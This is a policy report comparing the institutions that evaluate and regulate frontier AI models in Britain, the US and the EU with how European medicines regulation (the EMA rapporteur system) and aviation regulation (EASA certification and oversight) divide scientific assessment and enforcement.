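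Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that the agreements allow tests before and after release, and that developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. The agreements thus give CAISSI the kind of access that the AI Office would have to demand under Article 92.

The centre is less able to use that access. NIST's careers page describes small teams that work in person in Washington and San Francisco and are open only to American citizens. The Associated Press reports that the centre hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now also runs the centre. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

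Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Outsiders would struggle to spot suppression while the centre publishes nothing. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

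Outside companies build some of what the small staff can't. In October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described DualChem, a test by the company Scale AI that should help government agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. The arrangement resembles the AI Office's tender and has a similar weakness, since Scale also sells data to AI developers.

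The federal government also evaluates models outside CAISI. An executive order of June 2026 created a classified assessment of models' cyber abilities, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, sets the threshold and decides which models reach it. Developers that volunteer to take part then give the government those models for up to 30 days before first releasing them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

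The federation objects that one official both writes the standard and applies it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models and leave the decision to the agencies. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for income. The extra step would take time, and the window is only 30 days.

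### The states as enforcers

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI developers. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes New York's law, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's.

| State law | Takes effect | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
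| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Undergo an annual independent audit from 2028, among other duties |

New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. California's attorney general enforces SB 53, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison with the AI Act which found that SB 53 does not require developers to report near misses, and that California has no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report.

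These laws give state officials documents to read and incidents to follow up, while the companies do the testing. A state office can therefore start with lawyers and a few technical reviewers, but it will have difficulty when it doubts a company's report. If a developer reported that its model could not help with a cyber attack, the California attorney general would want to know how hard the company's testers had tried to get that help from it. CAISSI may have tested the same model, but it no longer publishes its research, and the NSA's assessments are classified. The state would have to get its evidence from the developer or hire an evaluator.

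In Illinois, an outside auditor will review each large developer every year, giving the state a second opinion without employing its own testers. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its safety framework could confirm that it ran every test it had promised without noticing that the tests were too easy. Auditors who rerun tests need the same scarce skills and access as other evaluators, and if the developer picks and pays them, they have a reason to be lenient.

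In June a US House committee advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A legal basis would make it harder for an administration to neglect or abolish the centre.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three later proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones. They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies. None had become law by 4 December 2026, and all three would leave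 stronger state laws in place. If any of them passes, a single federal department will handle both evaluation and enforcement, with the states as second enforcers, which is close to the European arrangement.

### Evaluators without powers elsewhere

Many other governments have set up evaluators before giving anyone the power to act on the evaluators' findings. Schwab and colleagues compared twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no frontier developer. They counted a developer as frontier if published estimates put the computing power used to train one of its models above California's 10^26 threshold. France and Canada stayed in the sample because Mistral's and Cohere's models fall below that threshold.

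The team read the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills directly and recorded each provision separately. They looked for duties to assess systemic risk, ways to evaluate models and verify claims, bans with some means of detecting breaches, and channels for reporting serious incidents. Where a jurisdiction had no such provision, they recorded that as a finding. People who knew each jurisdiction helped check the entries. Most AI policy trackers list only which laws and strategies exist, so they can't show which duties are missing.

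Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. The study counted 144 public bodies with some role, nine of them dedicated AI regulators. About four in five of the 144 had mandates older than the rules on general-purpose AI. Eleven jurisdictions had evaluation bodies without a link to the enforcement duties in the study, and almost no evaluation body in the sample could act on its results. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample required developers to evaluate their models.

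The study is a working paper that counts legal provisions and does not measure a body's ability to evaluate models. It gives a vague line in a strategy the same weight as a detailed statutory duty, so the 22% is not a measure of how much regulation binds anyone. The counts also leave out how many testers a body employs, whether developers give it access, and whether ministers act on its advice, so AISI would look the same in 2023 and today. The sample excludes American law. The pattern is still strong enough to show that Britain's choice is a common one. A government that hosts no frontier developer can set up an evaluation team with a budget and a ministerial decision, while a binding duty on a foreign company requires a law and some means of enforcing it abroad.

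### Whether evaluators should also enforce

Supporters of separation expect developers to be more open with a body that can't punish them, because anything they tell the AI Office could lead to a fine. This is plausible, and AISI's early access is consistent with it, but the evidence is thin. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a powerful model in May 2026, less than three months before the AI Office gained its powers, so the prospect of enforcement didn't deter it. Nobody will know how developers behave under real enforcement until the Office opens an evaluation under Article 92.

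Supporters also argue that skilled people prefer research to regulation. Uuk told Transformer that many AISI staff may be able to work entirely on advanced models because they are outside a regulatory system. The AI Office, by contrast, has well over 100 responsibilities. But the American centre, which also has no enforcement duties, has small teams and keeps losing its leaders. AISI's advantages over the American centre are money, steadier political support and the freedom to hire foreigners, and a regulator could have all of those if its legislators allowed it.

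The main objection to evaluators without enforcement powers is that a developer can ignore a bad result. If AISI found that a model could help an amateur build a weapon and the developer released it anyway, ministers would have no AI law to use against the company. Evaluators without such powers get most of their leverage from publishing their results, so the American centre lost much of its influence when it stopped publishing.

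The United States has long combined testing and regulation of cars in one agency. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national safety standards, as the Associated Press points out. It doesn't need manufacturers' cooperation to test cars because anyone can buy one. An evaluator that wants a frontier model before release, or without its filters, has to get it from the developer, so cooperation matters more in AI.

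Parliament could guarantee AISI access to models without giving it enforcement powers, by requiring developers to give it their models before release and letting a separate regulator fine those that refuse. AISI would keep its researchers and stay out of prosecutions, and its access would no longer depend on goodwill, at least until the US government objected. Developers might be less open, since a company that hands over a model only because it must will probably share little else. The regulator would also need enough technical staff to understand AISI's reports, so the government would still have to find some evaluators for it.

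## Medicines: national experts working through a European agency

Britain and the United States separate the people who test frontier models from the people who enforce the law, whereas European medicines regulation combines evaluation and decision in one procedure. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), created in 1995 and now based in Amsterdam, gives a single scientific verdict on a new medicine for all 27 member states. Most of the scientists behind that verdict work for national agencies, and the EMA coordinates them. Some proposals for AI enforcement would copy this method.

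EMA's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026) puts the agency's own staff at 1,035. It can also call on more than 5,000 experts whom the member states make available, from full-time assessors to specialists whom a committee consults occasionally. Its final budget for 2025 was €600.2 million. Evaluating medicines and related business, which companies pay for, brought in 91.4% of its income, and the EU budget provided 8.3%. The AI Office, by comparison, had just over 140 staff in June 2026 and a panel of 60 outside experts.

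### One application, from the company to the Commission

Suppose a company in Lyon has developed a drug for a rare lung cancer. It can't apply in France alone, because the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses all new medicines for cancer, diabetes, rare diseases and several other conditions. The company sends the agency one file with its laboratory studies, manufacturing data and clinical trial results.

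EMA's committee for human medicines, the CHMP, gives the verdict. Each member state and each associated state in the European Economic Area, such as Norway, appoints one member and an alternate. According to EMA's *CHMP members*, the committee can add up to five more people when it lacks expertise in a field.

The committee first needs a rapporteur, the national expert who leads the assessment with a team from a national agency, and a co-rapporteur with a second team. The chair chooses both from members who volunteer. EMA's *Procedural advice on CHMP/CAT/PRAC rapporteur/co-rapporteur appointment principles* (2025) lists the selection criteria, including the team's scientific competence, experience with similar files and record of delivering on time. In principle, neither rapporteur may have coordinated EMA's earlier scientific advice on the same product, because they would be judging a development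 plan they had helped to shape. EMA can make an exception for only one of the two, and only if nobody else has comparable expertise. It revised these rules in February 2025 after court rulings and a recommendation from the European Ombudsman. The AI Office has a similar problem with contractors who may have to judge safeguards they helped design.

Suppose the chair picks the Swedish member as rapporteur and the Austrian member as co-rapporteur. Both rely on their home agencies' staff and resources, but EU law bars their governments from giving them instructions that conflict with their duties to EMA.

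EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step* describes what happens next. The Swedish and Austrian teams study the file separately and each write a report. They send both reports to the whole committee with a draft list of questions for the company. Other committee members check whether the reasoning in the reports is sound, while two members of EMA's safety committee examine the company's plan for managing the drug's risks. All of them discuss their comments at a peer review meeting and merge the two reports into one. The rapporteurs can also recommend an inspection of the factory or a trial site, which national inspectors carry out.

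By day 120 the committee adopts its questions and stops the clock while the company answers them, usually for up to three months. The rapporteurs then update the report. By day 180 the committee normally has a shorter second list of questions, and the company gets about another month to answer. If major objections remain, the company may have to explain itself to the committee in person. The committee can also consult outside specialists, practising doctors and patients.

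The committee must adopt its opinion by day 210. With the clock stops, which don't count toward that limit, the assessment usually lasts about a year. The committee usually agrees by consensus. If it can't, the majority view prevails, and EMA publishes the dissenting opinions with the dissenters' names. The European Commission then has 67 days to make the legal decision, which applies throughout the Union. In 2025 EMA recommended 104 new human medicines, 38 of them with a new active substance, and the committee rejected seven.

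A company whose drug is rejected has 15 days to ask for a re-examination. A different rapporteur and co-rapporteur then have up to 60 days to review the points it disputes, without considering new evidence. The committee rejected the Alzheimer's drug Leqembi in July 2024 and, after a re-examination, recommended it that November for a narrower group of patients.

EMA pays for two assessments of most new medicines so that each team can catch the other's mistakes, a check that a single evaluator in Brussels would lack. Agencies that lead neither assessment may also check the work. *Assessing the credibility of a drug's effects*, a study of the Dutch medicines agency, explains that the Dutch evaluate both the drug and the rapporteurs' reports before the committee meets, even when other countries are in charge. But all the teams work from the same company file, so if the company's trials were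 too short to reveal a side effect, a second reading of them won't reveal it either.

### How the money and the work are divided

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/568* (2024) governs the fees that companies pay to EMA and the payments EMA makes to national agencies for their assessments. Both should reflect the cost of the work, and an agency gets the same amount for the same type of task whichever country it is in. The rules took effect in January 2025. That year EMA paid national agencies €234.7 million, a third more than in 2024 and almost 39% of its revenue, according to EMA's *Key figures in 2025*.

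The largest part of that money, €84.6 million, came from annual fees for medicines already on the market. National agencies received €44.9 million for assessing applications for new human medicines. A rapporteur normally stays with a medicine after approval and assesses new information about it, so one successful application can bring an agency years of work and income. This makes it easier for the agency to hire permanent staff than if it depended on one-off contracts for its income.

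EMA publishes the payments by country, and they are very uneven:

| Country | All payments from EMA, 2025 | Of which for new human medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | €30.9 million | €6.4 million |
| Netherlands | €26.4 million | €4.5 million |
| Sweden | €22.3 million | €4.4 million |
| France | €18.0 million | €4.0 million |
| Austria | €14.3 million | €3.5 million |
| Italy | €8.5 million | €1.1 million |
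| Portugal | €7.2 million | €0.9 million |
| Romania | €1.0 million | €0.5 million |
| Bulgaria | €61,000 | None |
| Cyprus | €3,500 | None |

The top four received about 42% of the total, while Bulgaria, Cyprus, Greece, Luxembourg and Romania together received less than 1%. Population doesn't explain the pattern, since Sweden earned 23 times as much as Romania, which has almost twice as many people, and Austria earned far more than Italy. The payments are only a rough measure of current work, because they also cover the upkeep of medicines that an agency took on years ago.

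Denmark's rapporteurships show the same pattern. In 2024 the committee's members shared 235 assignments as rapporteur or co-rapporteur for human medicines. Denmark had 14, according to the Danish Medicines Agency's *Centralised authorisation procedure 2025*. An equal split among the participating countries would have given it about eight. In the first half of 2025 it had 7 of 103. The Danish agency tracks its share because it wants as much influence as possible over decisions on new medicines.

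Bulgaria leads almost no assessments, even though flat payments ought to favour countries with lower salaries, where an agency could hire more assessors with the same money. This suggests that the payment per task isn't the main obstacle. The selection criteria may be part of the explanation. They favour experience, which agencies gain by winning assignments, so the established agencies keep their lead.

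*Towards a Unified European View of Clinical Evidence* argues that the network has disproved early fears that central assessment would cause a decline at national level. The payments support that claim for Sweden, the Netherlands and perhaps a dozen other countries, but they provide much less evidence about Bulgaria or Cyprus.

The network's strength also depends on work that EMA does not handle. Member states still authorise 90% of the medicines entering the EU market through national procedures, and most of these are generics (copies of older drugs). Assessors in Stockholm or Vienna therefore review applications all year, and an EMA assignment is a harder version of their normal job. Market surveillance authorities have no comparable routine work on AI models, so appointing a rapporteur from Portugal's telecoms regulator would not create a team to support that person.

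### Multinational teams and the loss of the British agency

EMA's main remedy for the uneven spread of expertise is the multinational team. A rapporteur can recruit assessors from other countries, and the participating agencies divide the fee. An agency with one excellent toxicologist and no statisticians can take part in a difficult assessment without staffing all of it. EMA "strongly encouraged" such teams in its 2025 rules to increase capacity and competence. The rapporteur remains responsible for the result, so a weak contribution from one country should be noticed.

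Teams like these spread experience slowly, and Brexit removed a great deal of it at once. In 2015 the British medicines agency was rapporteur in 15% of the procedures of EMA's human medicines and safety committees, according to *Evaluating the impact of Brexit on the pharmaceutical industry*. Its inspections led to a quarter of that year's manufacturing certificates for sites outside the EU. It had also helped Malta, Latvia and the Czech Republic build up their own agencies.

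EMA had to find new rapporteurs for the British products. *Brexit*, a trade-press article on the handover, describes some of the rules. Where Britain had been co-rapporteur, the peer reviewer on the file took over, up to fifteen medicines per national authority. On the safety committee, each authority received at most five medicines as rapporteur, and EMA also considered the authority's expertise and existing workload. The limits show that EMA worried about overloading the remaining agencies.

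The network could absorb the loss of the British agency because several agencies had already worked on each file. A peer reviewer from Dublin, for example, would have known the drug and its weak points before taking over the file. If only the British agency had held the files or had trained assessors, its departure could have left hundreds of medicines without competent supervision. The handover rules don't show how much quality suffered, and a team with decades of experience takes much longer to replace than a named rapporteur.

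Brexit also left EMA with the lease on its old London offices. EMA has sublet them but remains liable to the landlord until 2039, and it puts the remaining rent and charges at €328 million. Its management board complains that the agency has to act as a landlord in a foreign country.

### What every agency can see

The rapporteur system relies on all national agencies having access to the evidence. Companies submit applications electronically to a common repository, where every agency can open the full file. A Portuguese assessor who doubts a Swedish report can look up the trial data behind it. In the Lisbon case, by contrast, the Portuguese authority would have to ask the AI Office for facts about the model.

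Medicines law makes this openness easier to obtain. A company can't sell the drug until the Commission authorises it, so it has to hand over the file first. The AI Act requires no such approval for general-purpose models, so developers can release a model first, and the AI Office then has to ask for the evidence.

Sharing continues after approval through EudraVigilance, EMA's database of suspected side effects. It receives reports on all medicines authorised in the EU, including those that a single country approved, and took in almost 1.8 million reports on human medicines in 2025. Both EMA and the national agencies must monitor it for signals, meaning information that a medicine may be causing a harm that needs investigation. A single report proves little, because a patient can have a heart attack that was not caused by the drug they were taking. Combining reports from many countries can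 reveal a pattern that no one country has enough cases to detect.

EMA reviewed 1,201 potential signals in 2025. Its safety committee assessed 60 signals, 33 validated by EMA staff and 27 by member states. By the end of the year, 26 had led to new warnings or other changes in the product information, 12 needed only routine monitoring, one had led to a formal review and 21 were still open. Almost half of the signals came through national agencies, which is good evidence that giving several authorities the same data helps them find problems that a central team might miss or find later. No AI database yet gives authorities across the Union shared data in this way.

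Wide access requires strict rules on conflicts of interest. Experts must declare their interests every year, and EMA publishes the declarations with their CVs. EMA's staff then check each expert's interests against the specific task. Since May 2025, an expert with a current interest in a product can't work on that product or on others for the same condition. Experts who have worked for a drug company, advised one or run its trials face a three-year cooling-off period. An expert who tells EMA they are about to join a company immediately loses all access to EMA's work.

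EMA examined the declarations of interests of 934 new experts in 2025 and found errors in 46. Fifteen of the 46 omitted recent jobs, consultancies or trial work that appeared in the experts' CVs. EMA also investigated two experts who had failed to declare interests incompatible with their work, and concluded that neither had done so deliberately or through gross negligence. In more serious cases, including leaks of confidential information, it can open a breach-of-trust procedure.

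Medicines regulators can find enough experts under a three-year rule because many scientists have spent their careers in public agencies and hospitals, which is not yet true of the people who test frontier models.

### Laboratories that test for one another

Assessors judge a medicine mainly from documents, so Official Medicines Control Laboratories, which are public and independent of the manufacturers, check that the tablets in pharmacies match the documents. The European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines, a Council of Europe body in Strasbourg, has coordinated their network since the mid-1990s.

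For medicines that the Commission has authorised, EMA runs a sampling and testing programme with the directorate. Inspectors collect packs in several countries, and selected laboratories test them. A laboratory might check how much active ingredient a tablet contains, whether it dissolves properly and whether it contains impurities. The other authorities receive the results and don't need to repeat the tests, so a small country can rely on equipment it doesn't own.

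The division of labour is strictest for vaccines and medicines made from blood, which vary more from batch to batch than ordinary tablets do. EU law lets a member state demand an official test of each batch before sale. But once one member state's authority has tested a batch and found that it meets the approved specifications, no other state can require a second test.

Countries accept each other's results because the laboratories audit one another and the directorate sends them identical samples to see whether they get the same answer. A laboratory that reports 92 milligrams when the others report 100 learns of the problem before a real case depends on its measurement. AI evaluators could make a similar comparison with an open-weight model, since every laboratory can run exactly the same version. Agreement would be harder to reach because AI evaluators have no standard for elicitation comparable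 to chemists' published reference methods.

Market checks catch faults. EMA confirmed 167 quality defects in 2025, including those reported by manufacturers, and 11 led to recalls. None of the recalls was in the most serious class, though two were unclassified.

### Delays, shortages and dependence on companies

European patients often get new medicines later than Americans do. *Regulatory policy and pharmaceutical innovation in the United Kingdom after Brexit* compared approval dates across four agencies. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 86% of the novel medicines before any of the others. The median lag was 320.5 days for the EMA, 348 for the British agency and 438 for the Swiss. Companies often apply in the United States first, and the study could not separate late applications from slow assessment, so these figures are not a simple ranking of agencies. Still, they suggest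 that Britain gained no obvious speed in its first year of deciding alone.

Some of the delay arises while the clock is stopped. The two usual pauses add up to about four months, but in 2025 the total averaged 159 days, down from a peak of 205 in 2022. EMA says it has tightened control. Since September 2024 its committees have discussed every request for more time, and without two older cases the 2025 average would have been 147 days. EMA also wants assessors to ask fewer questions that are "nice-to-haves", and it meets companies earlier to discourage them from applying before their evidence is ready. These measures mostly address the companies' share of the delay and do little for an agency that is short of staff.

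Citeline's *EU Project To Boost Capacity Of Medicines Regulatory Network* describes a network with more work and too little expertise in new areas of science. PharmTech (2026) reports that Rui Santos Ivo, the chair of EMA's management board, wrote of "shared pressures on resources, expertise and capacity". The work is slow even for experienced teams assessing a drug the agencies already know. In a small sample that EMA says is not fully representative, a rapporteur's team spent an average of 277 hours on one major change to an authorised medicine, and the co-rapporteur's team spent 135, a total of about ten weeks of one person's time.

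EMA has responded by trying to make better use of the same people. According to *Key achievements in 2025*, the agency began a two-year pilot in March 2025 in which a single rapporteur assesses simpler applications for biosimilars, which are close copies of existing biological medicines. It has also simplified its report templates and let centres of excellence lead in their specialities, and a joint training centre advertised 121 events to the network during the year. EMA says these changes have freed capacity in assessment teams but gives no figure. The pilot removes the second assessment, which is reasonable for a copy of a well-known drug but would be a poor choice for a new one.

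A more basic weakness is that the company runs the trials and chooses what to measure. Assessors traditionally receive the company's analysis. They can question it or send inspectors to the trial site, but they don't repeat the trial. EMA is trying to depend less on that analysis. It is piloting the use of individual patient data, which lets regulators rerun the company's calculations. It also has a network of 33 data partners that hold health records on more than 180 million people in 16 European countries. A study using that network helped the safety committee confirm that the antibiotic doxycycline is not linked to a higher risk of suicidality.

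AI evaluators have one advantage over medicines regulators because a competent tester with access to a model can run a new experiment on it in days, while a new drug trial takes years and needs patients. A public body can therefore produce its own evidence about AI models.

A separate concern is that relying on company fees gives EMA a reason to keep companies happy and approve their products. More than half of its fee income in 2025, about €305 million of €544 million, came from annual charges on medicines already on the market, so approvals do increase its future revenue. But any one decision has little effect on the budget, since the top tier of annual fee averaged about €228,000 per medicine, less than 0.04% of revenue. Companies also pay for an assessment whatever the outcome, they can't take their application to a rival European agency, and legislators set the fees. Under the regulation,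 EMA is a public authority and must protect its independence. Fee funding is most dangerous where companies can choose their evaluator, which is closer to the position of AI auditors.

When states disagree about what the evidence means, they can vote within the CHMP and publish their dissent. For medicines that several countries have authorised separately, a safety concern or a dispute between countries can lead to a referral, in which EMA assesses the medicine or a whole class of medicines for the Union. The Commission then issues a binding decision. If the dispute concerns only nationally authorised medicines, a coordination group of the member states can sometimes settle it, and the Commission decides only if the group can't agree unanimously. The AI Act also sends disputes about national measures to the Commission, but it provides no standing committee of national scientists to assess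 the evidence first.

### The reform of the committees

EMA has seven scientific committees, and some medicines have to pass through several of them. A gene therapy for a rare childhood disease can involve separate committees for advanced therapies, rare diseases, children's medicines and safety before the CHMP adopts its opinion. The same small group of specialists may have to explain the drug repeatedly.

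In 2023 the Commission proposed keeping two main committees for human medicines, the CHMP and the safety committee, and replacing the others with working parties and a pool of experts. It also proposed shortening the standard assessment from 210 days to 180. Fewer committees would save assessors' time, but countries would lose seats in the specialised bodies where some of their experts now gain experience.

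The Council and Parliament reached a political agreement on the reform in December 2025, and EMA expects the new law to apply from late 2028. EMA's management board has set up a structure to oversee the change and has begun discussing future ways of working with the committees. The Commission's proposal kept the rapporteurs, so national teams would still do the assessments but would have 30 fewer days for each one.

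## Aviation: central certification and national inspection

European medicines regulation uses national scientists even for its central decisions, but in aviation the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Cologne employs most of the engineers it needs. EASA certifies each aircraft design once for the whole Union, because a fault in a design affects every airline that flies it. National authorities oversee most of the airlines, airports and crews. The AI Act separates models from systems along similar lines and for a similar reason.

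### From a club of authorities to an agency

European countries used to certify aircraft separately. Learmount, a journalist who covered the change for the trade press, explains that a manufacturer might have to build a different version for each country, which raised costs. In 1970 several national authorities began to write common technical codes through a body that became the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA). Europalov's *EASA-forordningen 2002*, a Norwegian guide to European law, describes the JAA as a form of cooperation in which authorities reached professional agreement on safety standards.

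The JAA had no legal power. Its members could examine a design together, but each country then issued its own certificate, and a common rule took effect only where national law adopted it. Klaus Koplin, the JAA's secretary general, predicted that creating a politically acceptable agency with full powers would be the biggest challenge yet. EASA opened on 28 September 2003, and Flight International reported that the new agency could turn the JAA's codes into EU law. EASA at first dealt only with certification, airworthiness and maintenance, and later took on the rules for airline operations. The JAA closed on 30 June 2009, according to SKYbrary's *European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)*.

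Europe's aviation engineers had worked together for more than thirty years before an agency could make decisions that bound their governments, whereas the AI Office received its legal powers while it was still recruiting staff to use them.

### The present division of work

Article 62 of Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the current basic law, requires the Commission, EASA and the member states to cooperate in a single safety system (EASA, *Article 62*, 2018).

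| What needs approval | Who approves and oversees it |
|---|---|
| Designs of aircraft, engines and propellers, and the companies that design them | EASA |
| Factories | National authorities, but EASA for Airbus and for sites outside the EU |
| Airlines, flight schools and maintenance firms based in the EU | National authorities, unless someone requests a transfer |
| Airports, pilots and air traffic controllers | National authorities |
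| Foreign airlines that fly to the EU | EASA |

EASA also drafts the technical rules. EASA's *SECTION I* (2018) protects its engineers by barring the Commission from changing the content of those rules without first coordinating with the agency. The AI Office has no such protection because it is part of the Commission.

EASA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report (CAAR) 2024* (2025) reports 783 staff at the end of 2024, more than five times as many as the AI Office had in mid-2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Statement of revenue and expenditure for the 2026 financial year* (2026) authorises 700 posts at the agency, plus 130 contract staff and national experts on loan. Of its €259.1 million budget, companies pay €171.3 million in fees and charges, and the EU contributes €45.2 million. Most of the rest is a balancing item of €37.6 million, almost all of which reappears on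 the spending side as provisions.

Fees pay for most certification work. The EU contribution mainly pays for jobs that no company would buy, such as auditing a national authority. The fee estimate for 2026 is 22% higher than 2025's because EASA has been struggling to cover its costs. ERA, an association of regional airlines, reports in *EASA feedback on Fees and Charges 2026* that a study group set up by EASA's management board wanted revenues to cover all costs. A committee of member states has approved a draft of the new fee rules, according to Europalov's *Avgifter og gebyrer pålagt av Det europeiske flysikkerhetsbyrå EASA* (2025).

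Despite its size, EASA lacked staff in several fields in 2024, so foreign companies seeking European approvals had to wait. The agency warned that delays could lead to applications being withdrawn or rejected. Many of its experienced staff are also approaching retirement.

### How a design gets its certificate

In July 2024 EASA certified the A321XLR, a long-range version of an existing Airbus jet, after a five-year process. It has an additional fuel tank built into the rear of the fuselage, which could endanger the passengers above in a fire or a hard landing.

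A company like Airbus needs EASA's approval as a design organisation before it can certify a large aircraft. EASA's *From idea to the sky* says the organisation has to show that it has the right procedures, skills and resources. It must have engineers who independently check their colleagues' work and sign that each part meets the rules. At the end of 2024, EASA oversaw 330 approved design organisations, six of which had more than 1,000 people in their design offices.

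EASA's *Airworthiness of type design* (2024) sets out what happens once a company applies:

1. **Application.** A project certification manager checks that the company is eligible and assembles specialists to suit the project's complexity. EASA can instead give the job to a national authority at this point, with a purchase order.
2. **Certification basis.** The company explains the design, and EASA fixes the list of rules that it must meet.
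3. **Certification programme.** The company proposes how it will show compliance with each rule, for example by calculation, laboratory test or flight test. EASA then decides which parts of that work it will examine itself.
4. **Verification.** EASA's specialists read data, watch tests, audit and join test flights for the parts they chose.
5. **Certificate.** The company declares that the aircraft meets every rule and that it knows of no feature that could make it unsafe. Each specialist signs a statement of satisfaction, and EASA issues the certificate.

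The certification basis is normally the set of rules in force on the day the company applies, so the rules don't change while it is building. EASA's *21.B.70 Certification specifications* allows some exceptions. For example, if the company can't meet a rule, EASA can accept an alternative, provided other features make the design equally safe. When a feature is so new that no rule covers it, EASA writes a special condition, as it did for the A321XLR's tank.

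EASA calls its choice in the third step its "level of involvement". It considers how new and complex a feature is, how serious a failure would be, and how well the company has performed. It looks closely at a fuel tank in an unusual place but may not check a familiar type of seat fitting at all. EASA has to be selective because it received more than 2,000 applications for airworthiness and related approvals in 2024 and issued 1,830 certificates. It relies on the company's own engineers for everything it doesn't check.

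The filter works only if EASA knows enough about a design to identify its risky features. If a company describes one of them as minor, whether by mistake or on purpose, the agency's specialists may not examine it.

After certifying a design, EASA monitors it for as long as the aircraft flies. When it finds an unsafe condition, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or change the aircraft, or in the worst case to stop flying it. EASA issued 296 directives in 2024, including revisions and corrections, and 20 emergency ones. It also adopted 153 directives from foreign authorities. National authorities check that their airlines comply.

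### Moving experts to where the work is

EASA buys in a modest share of its labour. In 2024 it paid €24.5 million for 82,989 hours of work by national authorities and "qualified entities", outside bodies it has accredited. At EASA's standard of 1,600 hours a year, that is about 52 full-time people, against 782 of its own. The European Medicines Agency paid national agencies almost ten times as much in 2025. However, EASA's outsourced hours were 61% higher in 2024 than in 2020.

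EASA (2026) said in a June 2026 board decision that it would spread that year's €26 million over 3,500 contracts, an average of about €7,400 each. EASA pays for actual hours and travel, so it learns the full cost only at the end of the year. After trying several ways of budgeting for this and finding them ineffective or laborious, it set aside another €3.5 million in case the money ran out. Small contracts let a national engineer spend a week on a European project without moving permanently, but they take a lot of administration, with about eight full-time EASA staff managing outsourcing and invoicing companies.

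EASA can't always find the people it wants in other authorities. Stotles' *Outsourcing of FSTD Tasks to Qualified Entity*, a copy of a tender notice, shows that EASA was looking for flight simulator inspectors whom it could find "neither in EASA nor elsewhere in Europe". The notice presumably meant other public authorities, since a European research institute, the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, won the €3.15 million contract. EASA had to turn to the institute, much as the AI Office turned to private evaluators.

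*Regulation (EU) 2018/1139 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) also created a pool of European aviation inspectors. EASA and national authorities nominate inspectors if they can spare them. Any authority short of a skill can ask for help, and EASA coordinates the replies. The borrowed inspectors work under the instructions of the authority that asked for them, which stays responsible for the result. A small authority can therefore get a specialist without giving up the decision. The weakness is that nobody has to lend an inspector, and authorities are likely to be short of the same specialists at the same time.

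### Handing over a whole airline

A state or a company can also transfer responsibility. The European Commission proposed this as a voluntary option, alongside the pool, when it drafted the current law. Under Article 64, a member state can pass its duties to EASA or to another state. Under Article 65, a company that operates in more than one member state can ask EASA to oversee it (EASA, *FAQ n.136768*, 2022). States can also take joint responsibility for overseeing a company, but the Commission can make them change or revoke the arrangement if it doesn't meet the legal conditions.

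The best-known example is Wizz Air, a low-cost Hungarian airline with bases in many countries. Inspectors in Budapest had to supervise crews and aircraft that rarely returned to Hungary. FlightGlobal reports that EASA has been responsible for the airline's safety oversight since 1 August 2020, at the airline's request. Hungary kept control of the operating licence and route permits. When the group set up a Maltese airline in 2022, EASA issued its safety certificate and Malta issued its operating licence, according to Transport Malta's *Wizz Air Malta receives Air Operator's Certificate and Operating Licence* (2022).

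Daily News Hungary's *Wizz Air launches a new airline* reports that Patrick Ky, then EASA's director, saw an advantage in having one authority oversee several airlines of the same group in different countries. If Hungary and Malta had each supervised half of Wizz Air, neither would have seen how the group moved pilots and aircraft between them. Two Eurowings airlines, one German and one Maltese, followed Wizz Air to EASA oversight in January 2024, and EASA then listed four airlines under its certificates.

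Only four transfers have taken place in several years, so most airlines and governments evidently prefer the national arrangement. Transfers may weaken the authorities that lose the work. The Hungarian authority, for example, now gets less of the constant practice that comes from inspecting an airline the size of Wizz Air. Companies might also use a transfer to escape a strict national inspector, although EASA seems unlikely to be more lenient, since it audits every national authority.

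### Auditing the national authorities

EASA calls these audits standardisation inspections. Its inspectors, some of whom come from national authorities, visit an authority to check whether it has enough qualified staff, follows the common rules, and makes airlines fix the problems it finds. In 2024 EASA carried out 81 inspections, which took 1,560 working days, or about 19 each.

EASA reported 574 findings, though its breakdown adds up to 594. Most (381) concerned uneven application of the rules. Another 212 would become a safety problem if the national authority didn't correct them in time. One raised an immediate safety concern and required the authority to act at once. If an authority doesn't correct a problem, the Commission can take the state to court. EASA wrote six reports in 2024 to support such cases.

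These visits allow Portugal to rely on a Romanian safety certificate. Under the AI Act, no one makes similar visits to check whether a national authority's staff can carry out tests.

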